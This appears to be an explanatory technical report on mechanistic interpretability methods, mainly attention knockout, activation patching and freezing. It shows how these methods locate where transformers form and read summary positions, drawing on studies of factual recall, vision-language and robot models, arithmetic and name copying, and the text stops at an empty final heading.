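# Attention knockout and information-flow tracing for locating where summaries form in transformers

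## How transformers move information between tokens, and what a summary position is

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all large language models. Given a piece of text, a transformer computes a score for every possible next word. Attention knockout and information-flow tracing are methods for finding how one part of the text influences these scores. They identify the layer where information moves out of the words that express it, where it goes, and the layer where it reaches the answer. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks.

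A transformer sometimes collects information from a whole clause at a single token with little meaning of its own, such as a comma, and later uses it from there. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found this pattern while studying how models process positive and negative reviews, and named it the summarization motif in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. This report is about locating where such summaries form.

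### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Take the start of a review:

> The plot was dull, and overall the film was

If every word is one token, this has ten positions, with "dull" at position 4, the comma at 5 and the last "was" at 10. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. From then on each position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and the layers of the model change it only by adding to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update as

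$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of that layer's attention part, and $m_i^{l}$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. In most models, the MLP works on the stream after the attention output has been added to it. In a few, such as GPT-J, both parts start from $x_i^{l-1}$ and run in parallel. The formula omits layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part receives it.

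Layers only add to the stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Content can therefore stay at a position for many layers before anything uses it. After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an "unembedding" matrix to get one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

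### What one attention head does

The attention part of a layer consists of heads that work side by side and add up their outputs. Each head computes three shorter vectors from the stream at every position: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, where the $W$ matrices are fixed after training. Its output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

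with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The match between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ sets the weight $A_{ij}$, and the weights at each position sum to one. The value is what actually travels. Suppose that a head at the comma gives "dull" a raw score of 3, the comma itself 1, and the other three tokens 0. The softmax then puts 78% of the weight on "dull", 11% on the comma and about 4% on each of the rest, so the head adds to the comma's stream a vector that consists mostly of what it took from "dull".

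The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. It lets a position receive information from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones, so the comma can receive information from "dull" but not from "film". An attention edge is the link through which position $i$ reads position $j$ in a given layer and head.

An attention head's queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and its value and output matrices determine what information it moves from those tokens. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable.

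### Why content can cross positions only through attention

The MLP term $m_i^{l}$ depends only on the stream at position $i$, and layer normalisation and the unembedding also act on each position separately. One position's vector enters another's only through the sum over $j$ inside the attention heads. Without the heads, the prediction at the end of the review could depend only on the last word, "was", and in some models on its position in the text, so it would be the same for a dull plot as for a brilliant one.

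*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the field's standard division of labour, in which attention routes and combines information across positions, and MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. Attention brings information to the comma, and the MLPs there can rework it before later positions attend to it, so a summary at the comma need not be a copy of "dull".

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, turned the rule into a theorem and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. For a single head, they differentiate the output at position $i$ with respect to the (normalised) stream at an earlier position $j$:

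$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j} = A_{ij}\, W_O\left[\,W_V + \frac{(v_j - \bar v_i)\, q_i^{\top} W_K}{\sqrt{d}}\,\right]$$

where $\bar v_i$ is the weighted average of the values that the head collects. The first term in the bracket is the effect through the value: change "dull", and the head brings over something different. The second is the effect through the key: change "dull", and the head looks at it more or less than before. The attention weight multiplies both, so a head with zero weight on an edge passes on no small change at the other end.

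This result applies only to small changes. Xu and colleagues also construct a head whose weight on a token is about two billionths, yet replacing the token flips the output, because the new token's key receives attention that the old one's did not. They prove, conversely, that a head can put almost all its weight on a token and transmit nothing from it. Attention weights are therefore weak evidence of what a model uses, and most of the methods in this report intervene on the model instead of only inspecting those weights. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions, by carrying a running state along the text. What follows is about ordinary transformers.

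### Source, summary and output positions

In the review, "dull" is the source position, the token that holds the original content. Often there are several; one might count the whole clause "The plot was dull". The last "was" is the output position, where the model predicts the next token. If the comma collects the verdict of the clause in between, it is the summary position. The verdict can then reach the prediction by two routes:

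```
two-step route:   "dull"  --- write layer --->  ","  --- read layer --->  "was"
direct route:     "dull"  ------------------------------------------->  "was"
```

A write layer is one where attention moves content from the source positions into the summary position. A read layer is one where attention moves that content from the summary position to a later position.

Information must be written to a position at least one layer before later positions can read it from there. Attention in layer $l$ reads the streams as layer $l-1$ left them, so what the comma receives in layer 12 is available to later positions from layer 13 onward. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head may therefore have to compute something itself even though an earlier position also computes it, because the earlier position does so in a deeper layer, too late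 for the head to use.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced such a route through Qwen3-VL-8B, a 36-layer model that takes images and text. They asked it questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" about a strip of panels. Sixteen heads in layers 15 to 21 compare the word "star" with the image and write a pointer to the matching panel into that word's stream. Sixteen heads at the colon where the answer begins, mostly in layers 19 to 23, then read this pointer. The image tokens are the source, "star" is the summary position and the colon is the output position. The two ranges of layers overlap because, although each piece of content must be written before another head can read it, some heads may still be writing when others have begun to read.

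Both routes can be active at once, and often are in the cases studied so far. In the circuit that Tigges and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small, the final position reads the emotional words of a review directly and also reads the later, neutral token "movie", where other heads have gathered the sentiment. Their evidence for commas comes from a larger model and a different task. In Qwen3-VL, the pointer can also move from "star" to the colon either directly or through the tokens in between. Cutting the direct route left 99.7% of answers intact and cutting the indirect route left 90.6%, but cutting both left only 25.3%.

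The two-step route is not necessarily the main one. Xu and colleagues studied prompts that real programs had filled in with user queries and documents, and found that in Qwen3-8B the direct route carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing such an insert. Claims that a model forms a summary therefore need separate evidence.

### Four questions in place of one

"Where does the summary form?" runs together several things that an experiment has to keep apart:

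- In which layers is content written into the summary position?
- In which layers do later positions read it?
- Is the summary necessary, meaning that the answer suffers without it?
- Is it sufficient, meaning that it can produce the answer when the other routes do not supply the content?

To test the last two, researchers usually compare a run of the model on the original prompt with a run on a counterfactual prompt, which differs only in the fact under study (for example, "The plot was great, and overall the film was"). They save activations (the vectors inside the model) from one run and write them over the corresponding ones in the other. This technique is called activation patching.

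The choice of counterfactual determines which components the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in "The Louvre" identifies the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while an Italian version of the sentence identifies those that track the language. In the review, swapping "dull" for "great" traces the verdict but misses any component that only detects that the text is a review, since both prompts are reviews. The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that the commas line up.

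To test necessity, we run the original "dull" prompt but replace the comma's vector with the one from the "great" run. If the model still prefers "bad", the comma's original vector was not necessary for that preference. To test sufficiency, we run the "great" prompt with the comma's vector from the "dull" run and check whether the model now prefers "bad".

Neither result implies the other, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates. If either of two components can produce the answer alone (an OR gate), spoiling one doesn't change the answer, but restoring one is enough to recover it. If the answer needs both (an AND gate), spoiling either one breaks it, and restoring only one doesn't recover it. Qwen3-VL is close to the OR case. Thirty-two heads at the colon copy the letter from the panel. When only these heads and the word "star" could attend to the image, 95.1% of answers stayed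 right, so the heads are nearly sufficient. But when the experimenters blocked only these heads from the image, 88.2% of answers stayed right, because tokens before the colon had already picked up the letter.

In a real transformer, inserting the comma's vector from the "dull" run into the "great" run leaves the direct route still carrying "great" to the output position, so the output will probably be a compromise between the two. If restoring the comma's vector at layer 12 succeeds, it shows that the summary exists by that layer, but not that layer 12 wrote it, because the vector also contains everything the earlier layers put there.

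### Measuring the change

A compromise between two answers calls for a graded measure. The usual one is the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong answer:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{"bad"}) - \text{logit}(\text{"good"})$$

A component that makes adjectives in general more likely raises both logits equally, so it doesn't change the logit difference. The logit difference is also very nearly a linear function of the final residual stream, while probabilities are not. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

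However, the logit difference can make damage to the model look like a partial recovery of "bad". In the "great" run, the model favours "good", so the difference is negative. A patch that simply damages the model pushes all scores closer together, which raises the difference toward zero. Checking the two logits separately guards against this error.

There remains the question of what else may change when one component does. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, carry over two definitions from the theory of causal inference. Let $Y$ be the output measure, here the logit difference, on a prompt $u$, and let the experimenter change a component $Z$ from its normal value to $z'$. Then

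$$\text{total effect} = Y(u \mid Z = z') - Y(u)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(u \mid Z = z',\ \text{all other components as before}) - Y(u)$$

To measure the total effect, the experimenter lets every later layer recompute its output in response to the change. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter holds those outputs at their original values, so that only what $Z$ itself adds to the final stream can affect the result. Suppose a head at the output position adds 3 to the logit difference. Removing it has a direct effect of −3, but if a later layer adds 1 more than it otherwise would as a result, the total effect is −2. This kind of compensation is common and is called self-repair.

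A layer's total effect can also be much larger than its direct effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, because they influence the output through later layers.

Only components at the output position can have a direct effect on the prediction, because information from any other position must pass through at least one attention head to get there. The heads that write the verdict into the comma therefore have a direct effect of exactly zero, however much the answer depends on them. The token "dull" also has zero direct effect, even when it feeds the output by the direct route, because that route skips the summary position but still runs through a head.

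## Blocking attention edges

Since content crosses between positions only through attention, an experimenter can cut a suspected route and watch whether the answer suffers. Geva and colleagues introduced this test in their study of factual recall and called it attention knockout, on the model of gene knockouts in biology. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt that it answers correctly, and record the probability or the logit difference of the answer.
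2. Choose the edges to block (say, those by which the last "was" reads the comma) and the layers to block them in.
3. Run the prompt again with those edges closed in every head of the chosen layers. The later layers compute as usual from whatever they now receive.
4. Compare the two scores.

The difference is a total effect.

To close an edge, Geva and colleagues add a mask to the raw scores before the softmax:

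$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if the edge is blocked} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The softmax takes the exponential of each score, and $e^{-\infty} = 0$, so a blocked edge gets zero weight. The causal mask hides later tokens in the same way, and a knockout extends it to a few earlier ones.

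### Masking before the softmax or zeroing after it

The alternative is to let the softmax finish and then set the unwanted weight to zero. The two methods treat the remaining edges differently. Suppose that a head at the last "was" reads just four tokens, and the experimenter blocks the comma:

| | "The" | "dull" | "," | "was" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
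| Masked before the softmax | 0.714 | 0.143 | 0 | 0.143 | 1.000 |
| Zeroed after the softmax | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.700 |

Masking an edge rescales the other weights so that they sum to one again, multiplying each by $1/(1 - A_{ij})$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that the blocked edge had. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows in a short derivation that the two operations are identical apart from this factor. The factor is 1.43 here, but it would be 10 for an edge that held 90% of the weight.

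This can change an experiment's result. Suppose the values from "dull" and the comma each carry 2 units of evidence for "bad", and the other two values carry none. The intact head then delivers 0.8 units. Zeroing the comma leaves 0.2, while masking it leaves 0.29, because the head now draws more evidence directly from "dull". Masking shows what the head would do if it could not attend to the comma, whereas zeroing isolates the comma's own contribution but produces an output that is no longer a weighted average of the values, which it always was in training.

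As Geva and colleagues note, zeroing the values blocks an edge just as their mask does, but the two methods affect neighbouring edges differently, and the final outputs can differ. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares them on the first token in a model that controls a robot. From all 15 starting states, masking changed the robot's final action less than zeroing did. Directly after the attention step, however, masking had on average disturbed the computation more. The difference in the final action must therefore have arisen later, not because the reweighted tokens made up for the missing one. A small final effect is thus poor evidence that a block disturbed the computation little, and a study should state which method it used. Most of the transformer experiments below mask before the softmax.

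### Aiming the block at a summary

Two designs can locate the layers involved in a suspected summary at the comma. The first tests for write layers by blocking the edges through which the comma reads "The plot was dull", one layer or group of layers at a time. The second tests for read layers by blocking the edges through which later positions read the comma. In both designs, the candidates are the layers where blocking makes the answer worse. The label-word experiments use the first design when they block attention from the label words to the examples before them.

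Both designs can miss a summary. If heads write the verdict into the comma over layers 10 to 14, blocking only layer 12 leaves what layers 10 and 11 wrote, and layers 13 and 14 can still add the rest. The verdict may also reach the output indirectly, moving from the comma to "overall" and then to "was". A search for read layers should therefore block attention to the comma from every later position, not only from the output position.

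The direct route from "dull" to "was" can also hide the comma's role, just as each route compensated for the other in Qwen3-VL. Closing the direct route in all layers before varying the second block avoids this, because any remaining success must then depend on information that passed through the comma or some other token in between.

A positive result doesn't prove that the comma stores a summary either, because the blocked edge may have carried a signal that steers later attention.

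### Factual recall

Geva and colleagues ran the first knockout experiments to find read layers. They used sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) complete with "Apple". They kept only sentences that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They then blocked the last position from reading either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other tokens, which express the relation. Each block covered a window of nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

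Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35 to 45%. The last position thus takes in the relation before the subject, regardless of which comes first in the sentence.

Geva and colleagues also tested subjects of several tokens by blocking all but one of those tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the probability typically fell by 50 to 100% when the last subject token was among those blocked, and usually stayed intact when it was the only one left unblocked. The model has evidently gathered the relevant information about "Beats Music" at "Music" before the last position attends to it, so the last token of the name serves as a summary position.

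Attention supplies only part of the information at a token. Geva and colleagues decoded the vector at the last subject token into words and measured what share of the top 50 were related to the subject. Cancelling the early MLP outputs at that token, ten layers at a time, reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. A search for write layers would detect the pieces of the name arriving from other tokens, but not the facts that the MLPs then add at the last subject token.

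Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, repeated the main experiment on Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, families of language models built from state-space layers. These layers have no attention heads, but their output at one position can be written as a sum over earlier positions, with a coefficient for each pair of positions. In Mamba-1, the coefficient is the product of a term from the later position, a term from the earlier position, and the decay of the running state between them. Setting this coefficient to zero blocks the edge. The other coefficients don't change, because no softmax normalizes them.

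In tests on 672 facts that all the main models knew, using windows of nine layers, blocking the subject hurt predictions in the later-middle layers of every model, including GPT-2. The relation mattered in the early layers of GPT-2 but in the late layers of the Mamba models. When Endy and colleagues stopped the last position in Mamba-1 from reading itself in the final nine layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. This result remains unexplained, and without a control it could have been mistaken for evidence that those edges carry wrong answers.

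Endy and colleagues describe several limits of their method. Their blocks act on whole, consecutive layers, so they could miss a more scattered pattern. Knockout shows which connections matter but not what passes through them, and it does not cover operations such as gating. It also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so part of any change may come from the intervention itself. All these limits except the one about gating apply equally to transformers.

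### Single layers, windows and all layers

Blocking attention in a single layer gives the most precise location, but information can still move between the same two positions in another layer. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked windows of layers. They tried widths from 1 to 21 layers and almost always found the same two stages, with larger drops for wider windows. The exception was the relation information in GPT-2 XL, where blocking any single layer made no significant difference, apparently because several layers carry that information.

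Blocking attention across a window of layers locates an effect less precisely. If only layer 16 matters, a nine-layer window contains it whenever the window's centre lies anywhere from layer 12 to layer 20, so the plot shows a trough nine layers wide and does not reveal that a single layer is responsible. The trough's position also depends on how windows are labelled. Geva and colleagues label a window by its centre, while Endy and colleagues use its first layer, which would move the same trough to layers 8 to 16.

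The width of the blocked window has to be judged relative to the model's depth. In the smallest models that Endy and colleagues tested, a nine-layer window covered 37.5% of the layers. These models seemed far more fragile than the larger ones at that width, but with narrower windows the small and large models behaved similarly.

Comparing the effects of different window widths can also help show whether a route is concentrated in a few layers or spread over many. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5 and OpenVLA, two models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They blocked edges in single layers, in windows of 3, 5 and 7 layers, and in all layers. They proposed that if blocking all layers is destructive but blocking any single window has only a mild effect, the route is probably distributed over many layers. If blocking a narrow window causes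 a large drop, those layers are a candidate bottleneck.

In π0.5, the tokens that produce movement depend on the image. The robot completed 93.5% of a set of long tasks when the route from the image to these tokens was open, and none when it was closed in all layers. Local blocks reduced success to 4% at the most vulnerable layer, which points to a bottleneck. In OpenVLA, local blocks on the text reduced success to zero at several layers, and Shi and colleagues conclude that this model distributes the information more broadly.

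That conclusion doesn't quite follow from their rule. If the route were distributed, blocking any one window should have only a mild effect, because the open layers can do the work of the blocked ones. Here, blocking any one of many separate windows caused failure. This looks more like a chain of necessary steps, the AND gate of the earlier comparison, than like layers that can substitute for one another. The rule can also fail in the other direction. Blocking a window can have a mild effect because backup heads take over when the usual heads fail, so the intact model may still have had a bottleneck.

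### Controls

A fall in the score shows that the model needed the edges for something. It might have needed them just to function normally. Three comparisons help to separate the loss of a particular piece of content from general damage:

- Block other edges in the same layers, ones that should not carry the content.
- Block an equal number of randomly chosen tokens, to see how much any loss of that size hurts.
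- Check that accuracy stays intact on prompts where the blocked route should not matter.

Shi and colleagues compared the effects of blocking different tokens in two models. In π0.5, blocking the instruction tokens lowered the success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, while blocking the image tokens lowered it by 95.9. In OpenVLA, blocking a newline token lowered it by 0.4 points, while blocking the whole text prompt lowered it by 70.5. The large drops therefore depended on which route was blocked, although the newline is a fairly weak control because it is a single token. Shi and colleagues stress that knockout tests only whether a route is necessary, not whether it is sufficient.

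The first token of the text needs separate treatment because, in many transformers, heads put a large share of their attention on it whatever the word is, a pattern called an attention sink. Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking this position hurt the prediction whatever token it held. When they repeated their experiment with the first position left open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. For the relation, a steady drop of about 20% in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J shrank to less than 5%. The first position therefore accounted for up to a third of the largest drop for subjects and most of the steady early drop for the relation in GPT-J, but the two stages remained visible.

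Blocking attention to the first token may be so disruptive partly because softmax weights must sum to one. A token with most of the weight may add little to the residual stream, but masking it scales up the contributions of all the other tokens. In the film review, the first token, "The", is also part of the clause that a search for write layers would block, so attention to it should stay unblocked. Endy and colleagues found no such dependence on the first token in Mamba.

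### Distracting images and the text that absorbs them

If blocking an edge corrects a wrong answer, general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 28-layer model. They asked it multiple-choice questions about one image and then added five irrelevant images. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it in every rotation of the options.

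The extra images made 2,323 correct answers wrong and left 4,118 correct. Huynh and colleagues then blocked different sets of attention edges and counted how many of the 2,323 answers each block corrected. The last column gives the share of the 4,118 that each block made wrong.

| Blocked edges | Repaired, layers 0–8 | Repaired, layers 9–17 | Repaired, layers 18–27 | Repaired, all layers | Spoiled, layers 9–17 |
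|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position reading the distractors | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| All text after the images reading the distractors | 19% | 47% | 7% | 57% | 5% |
| Everything else reading the distractors | 34% | 56% | 7% | 76% | 5% |
| Each image reading anything before it | 29% | 10% | 3% | 12% | 57% |

Blocking attention from the answer position to the distractors repaired almost none of the broken answers, even when it was blocked in all layers at once. Blocking attention from all the later text to the distractors repaired nearly half of them, with only nine layers blocked. So most of the interference that this second block prevents must first pass into the question, the answer options or the other text after the images, and reach the answer position from there. This is the same two-step route as before, with the first step happening mainly in layers 9 to 17.

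The evidence for the second step is weaker. The answer position's attention to the question peaks at 46% in layer 14, in the middle of that range, but attention weights alone do not show that the model uses the information it attends to, and Huynh and colleagues did not block those edges. The experiment also does not identify a single summary token, because the blocked text spans many tokens.

The last row of the table shows the results of a remedy from earlier work that blocks attention between images. It made more than half of the correct answers wrong. This may be partly because the mask also stops every image from attending to the start of the prompt, including the first token, with the risks described above.

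### Disturbing all earlier tokens from a given depth

Knockout blocks selected attention edges. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) used a coarser intervention to find the layer from which the contents of earlier tokens no longer matter. They left the current position alone and intervened on all previous positions from layer $k$ on. They either froze those positions, so that higher layers kept reading their layer-$k$ states, or overwrote them with noise of the same magnitude.

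Freezing earlier positions after layer $k$ stops further writing into them but still lets later positions read from them. If the model still answers correctly, any summary it needed was complete by layer $k$. Noise destroys the stored content, so a correct answer then means that the summary had also been read by that layer.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz asked three 32-layer models for the capitals of 194 countries. Freezing the top half of the layers did not hurt performance, but adding noise did unless it was limited to about the top 30%. So in this task, the models finish writing information several layers before they finish reading it. Consistent with this, replacing the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" from another prompt made the models answer "Paris" if the swap came in early layers, but they still answered "Rome" if it came in the top third.

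The boundary depends on the task and the model, so a read layer found on one task does not predict where it will be on another. On single-digit addition and subtraction, Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, tolerated freezing from layer 16 but tolerated noise only in the top tenth of its layers. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, freezing became harmless to Mistral-7B only after 30 of its 32 layers, and noise hurt performance at every depth.

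### Keeping only a few edges

All of these experiments remove something from a working model. The opposite approach is to remove nearly everything and see which few edges suffice. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) did this for mental arithmetic, with prompts such as "3 + 4 + 5 =" that the model must answer immediately. The model might plausibly form a summary here by adding the first two numbers at an intermediate token, storing the result there and retrieving it later.

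Their design has three stages. In the first, the tokens wait: each is processed without any information about the other numbers in the prompt. Simply masking all edges from the first layer on does not work, and in their tests it left no correct answers at all. The tokens also lose the general context, such as the fact that they stand in a sum of three numbers. Mamidanna and colleagues therefore replace the stream at each position $t$, after $L$ waiting layers, with an average:

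$$\tilde{x}_t^{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,x_t^{L} \mid \text{token } t \text{ unchanged, the other numbers drawn at random}\,\right]$$

They call this context-aware mean ablation (CAMA). For the "4", it averages over many sums with a 4 in second place. The average keeps what those sums have in common and removes information about the 3 and the 5.

In the second stage, only the last position can attend to other positions. In the third, it can attend only to itself. Both stages use what Mamidanna and colleagues call attention-based peeking (ABP), a knockout mask that lists the edges to keep instead of the edges to block. Every token also keeps its edge to the first token, because removing that edge severely hurt performance.

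In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the waiting could last for the first 15 layers (0 to 14), and two layers of reading (15 and 16) were then enough. This stripped-down model reproduced 99.5% of the intact model's correct answers to sums of three numbers. With 59 of the 64 heads in those two layers also removed, accuracy was still 95.5%.

An ordinary knockout on the intact model supported the result. One layer at a time, Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to anything except itself and the first token. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every arithmetic task, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two. The two designs disagreed in one case, tasks of the form A − B − C. Blocking layer 13 in the intact model hurt performance on these tasks, yet the stripped-down model, in which no information about the other numbers moves in layer 13, still reproduced 99.5%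 of the correct answers. Evidently, the full model can rely on a layer that the task doesn't require.

By the same reasoning, this success shows only that three-number sums do not require a stored subtotal, since the last position can collect all three numbers and do the rest alone. It does not show whether the intact model also forms a subtotal somewhere, because a keep-only experiment removes every route except the one it tests. The result also does not extend far beyond bare arithmetic. When the same two numbers appeared in a short story about cookies or in a line of Python, the stripped-down model reproduced at most 2% of the correct answers, although the full model got nearly all of them right. Those prompts evidently need earlier tokens to exchange information before the last position reads them.

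## Stored content versus steered attention

Suppose that blocking attention from the comma to "The plot was dull" lowers the probability the model assigns to "bad". A plain knockout like this cannot show whether the comma stores the verdict or steers attention. In steering, information gathered at the comma can change queries and keys in later layers, and so affect how strongly the last "was" attends to "dull". The verdict then passes directly from "dull" to the last "was", without being stored at the comma.

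Steering occurs in real models. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Heads at the second "John" detect the repetition and write a signal there. Heads at the final "to" read this signal and write into the queries of name-copying heads, which then attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Cutting the second "John" off from the earlier words should therefore damage the answer, even though the second "John" never supplies the name "Mary" in this circuit.

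### Changed values and changed weights

Within a single head, an exact formula separates the two effects. Let a prime mark quantities after an intervention, and let Δ stand for the change. In the notation used so far, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, split the change in a head's output as

$$\Delta o_i = W_O \sum_{j} A'_{ij}\, \Delta v_j \;+\; W_O \sum_{j} \Delta A_{ij}\, v_j$$

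The first term is the effect of the changed values, weighted by the new attention weights. The second is the effect of the changed attention weights on the old values.

Suppose a head at the last "was" puts weights of 0.5 on "dull", 0.3 on the comma and 0.2 on a neutral token, whose values carry 2, 1 and 0 units of evidence for "bad". The head delivers 1.3 units. The experimenter then blocks the comma from attending to the clause. The comma's value drops to 0, and the head shifts 0.3 of its weight from "dull" to the neutral token, so it delivers 0.4 units. Of the 0.9 units lost, 0.3 come from the changed value and 0.6 from the changed weights.

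Changing attention weights can be enough to change a model's answer. Zou and colleagues added a vector to the residual stream at one of ten tokens and asked three models which token they had altered. They then redirected the attention of one or two late heads at the final position towards a different candidate. Averaged over the answer formats they tested, that candidate became the most frequent answer in every model, though the effect was weaker in Gemma-3-12B.

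### What each hypothesis predicts

An experimenter can test the hypotheses by freezing attention, which means saving the attention weights from an undisturbed run and using them in a disturbed one.

| Experiment | Storage predicts | Steering predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Block the comma from reading "dull", then restore the original attention weights of "was" | "bad" stays weakened | "bad" recovers |
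| Let the comma read "dull", but block every position after the comma from reading it | "bad" survives | "bad" is lost |
| Insert the comma's vector from the "great" prompt, with attention frozen | the answer moves towards "good" | the answer stays "bad" |

The first experiment works because "dull" comes before the comma. Blocking the comma's attention doesn't change the vectors at "dull", so restoring the attention weights restores the information that "was" gets directly from "dull". Both hypotheses can be partly true, in which case the recovery will be partial.

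### Copying a name from the prompt

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, ran versions of the first two experiments on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. The model had to repeat a name from its prompt. They used 100 names of well-known people, half one token long ("Einstein") and half two ("Emily Dickinson"), in five templates. The "friend" template contains the statement that Einstein is my friend, and the model must give the friend's name. In the "list" template, the model must pick out the person's name from apple, mouse, Einstein and flute. Of the other three templates, one presents the name as a plain fact, one in a visitors' register and one on a badge.

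He and colleagues sorted the completions into exact names, other forms of the right name, wrong names, answers without a name and garbled text. The name is the source here, and the final colon is the output position. All other tokens are context tokens, and those after the name are possible summary positions.

To find the layers that copy the name, they used a procedure of three passes that they call genie-in-a-bottle:

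1. Run the prompt up to the start of a chosen window of layers and save the vector at the name.
2. Run a control prompt with an unrelated token in place of the name. Insert the saved vector there at the start of the window, run to the end of the window, and save the vector at the final position.
3. Run the control prompt afresh, insert this second vector at the final position at the end of the window, and let the model finish its answer.

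Context tokens cannot read the name's position in any pass, so the final position can get the name only directly and inside the window. He and colleagues used one-token names and four of the templates, and excluded prompts where cutting off the context tokens already led to wrong or garbled answers.

Intervening in windows in the first half of the model never produced the name. With eight-layer windows, success peaked around layer 20, collapsed around layer 24 and partly recovered near the end. In the intact model, blocking the name in eight-layer windows also did the most damage in two late regions and little near layer 24. Two separate groups of late layers therefore seem to copy the name.

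He and colleagues then let the layers outside the window attend to the control token. Success generally rose, although this should have added a competing name. They conclude that early layers need to attend to the position even though they don't extract the name from it. Alternatively, the extra attention may just have brought the model closer to its normal state.

The experiment on the context tokens used attention lobotomy, which sets chosen attention weights to zero after the softmax. It cut every context token off from the name but let the final position read everything. Almost half the time, the model then gave another form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". In the friend and list templates it often failed altogether, answering "Mouse" instead of "Nobel", for example.

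In these two templates, the final position's attention to the name had fallen sharply in the late layers. When He and colleagues restored that attention to its original value in every head, nearly all answers again named the right person, exactly or in another form, as steering predicts.

In the other three templates, the model often lost the exact wording even though attention to the name hardly changed, so this kind of steering doesn't explain everything. He et al. infer that copying a name's tokens and extracting whom it refers to are different computations. However, they measured attention as the highest weight in any head of a layer, which could have missed a shift from one head to another.

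The context tokens need only brief access to the name. In the friend and list templates, He and colleagues restored these tokens' attention to the name in just two layers at a time (5–6, 12–13 or 19–20). Each pair substantially improved exact copying, and layers 5–6 seemed to help most. A researcher looking for write layers could easily have taken this as evidence that the model stores the name in the context at layers 5–6.

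The storage test contradicts that interpretation. He et al. let the context tokens attend to the name in all layers and blocked only the final position from attending to it. The model then almost always gave a wrong name or no name, so the context tokens had evidently stored little that the final position could use.

However, the test is somewhat biased against finding storage. If a head puts most of its weight on the name, zeroing that edge leaves the context tokens with only small weights, whereas masking it would redistribute the weight among the remaining tokens. The context might also hold the name in a form that no head at the final position reads.

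In one exception, He and colleagues added a fitting description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", and the number of correct answers rose substantially, though most answers were still wrong. Descriptions of other people didn't help, and "a human" barely did. The researchers conclude that a description can store a name if it is both true of the person and closely associated with them.

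They also argue that the model could not have guessed the name, because "a physicist" fits Newton as well as Einstein. But Einstein is a likely guess for a famous physicist, and guessing would produce the same pattern, in which a fitting description helps and a wrong or vague one helps little or not at all. A control prompt with the description but no name would show how often the model guesses correctly.

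### Storing where to look

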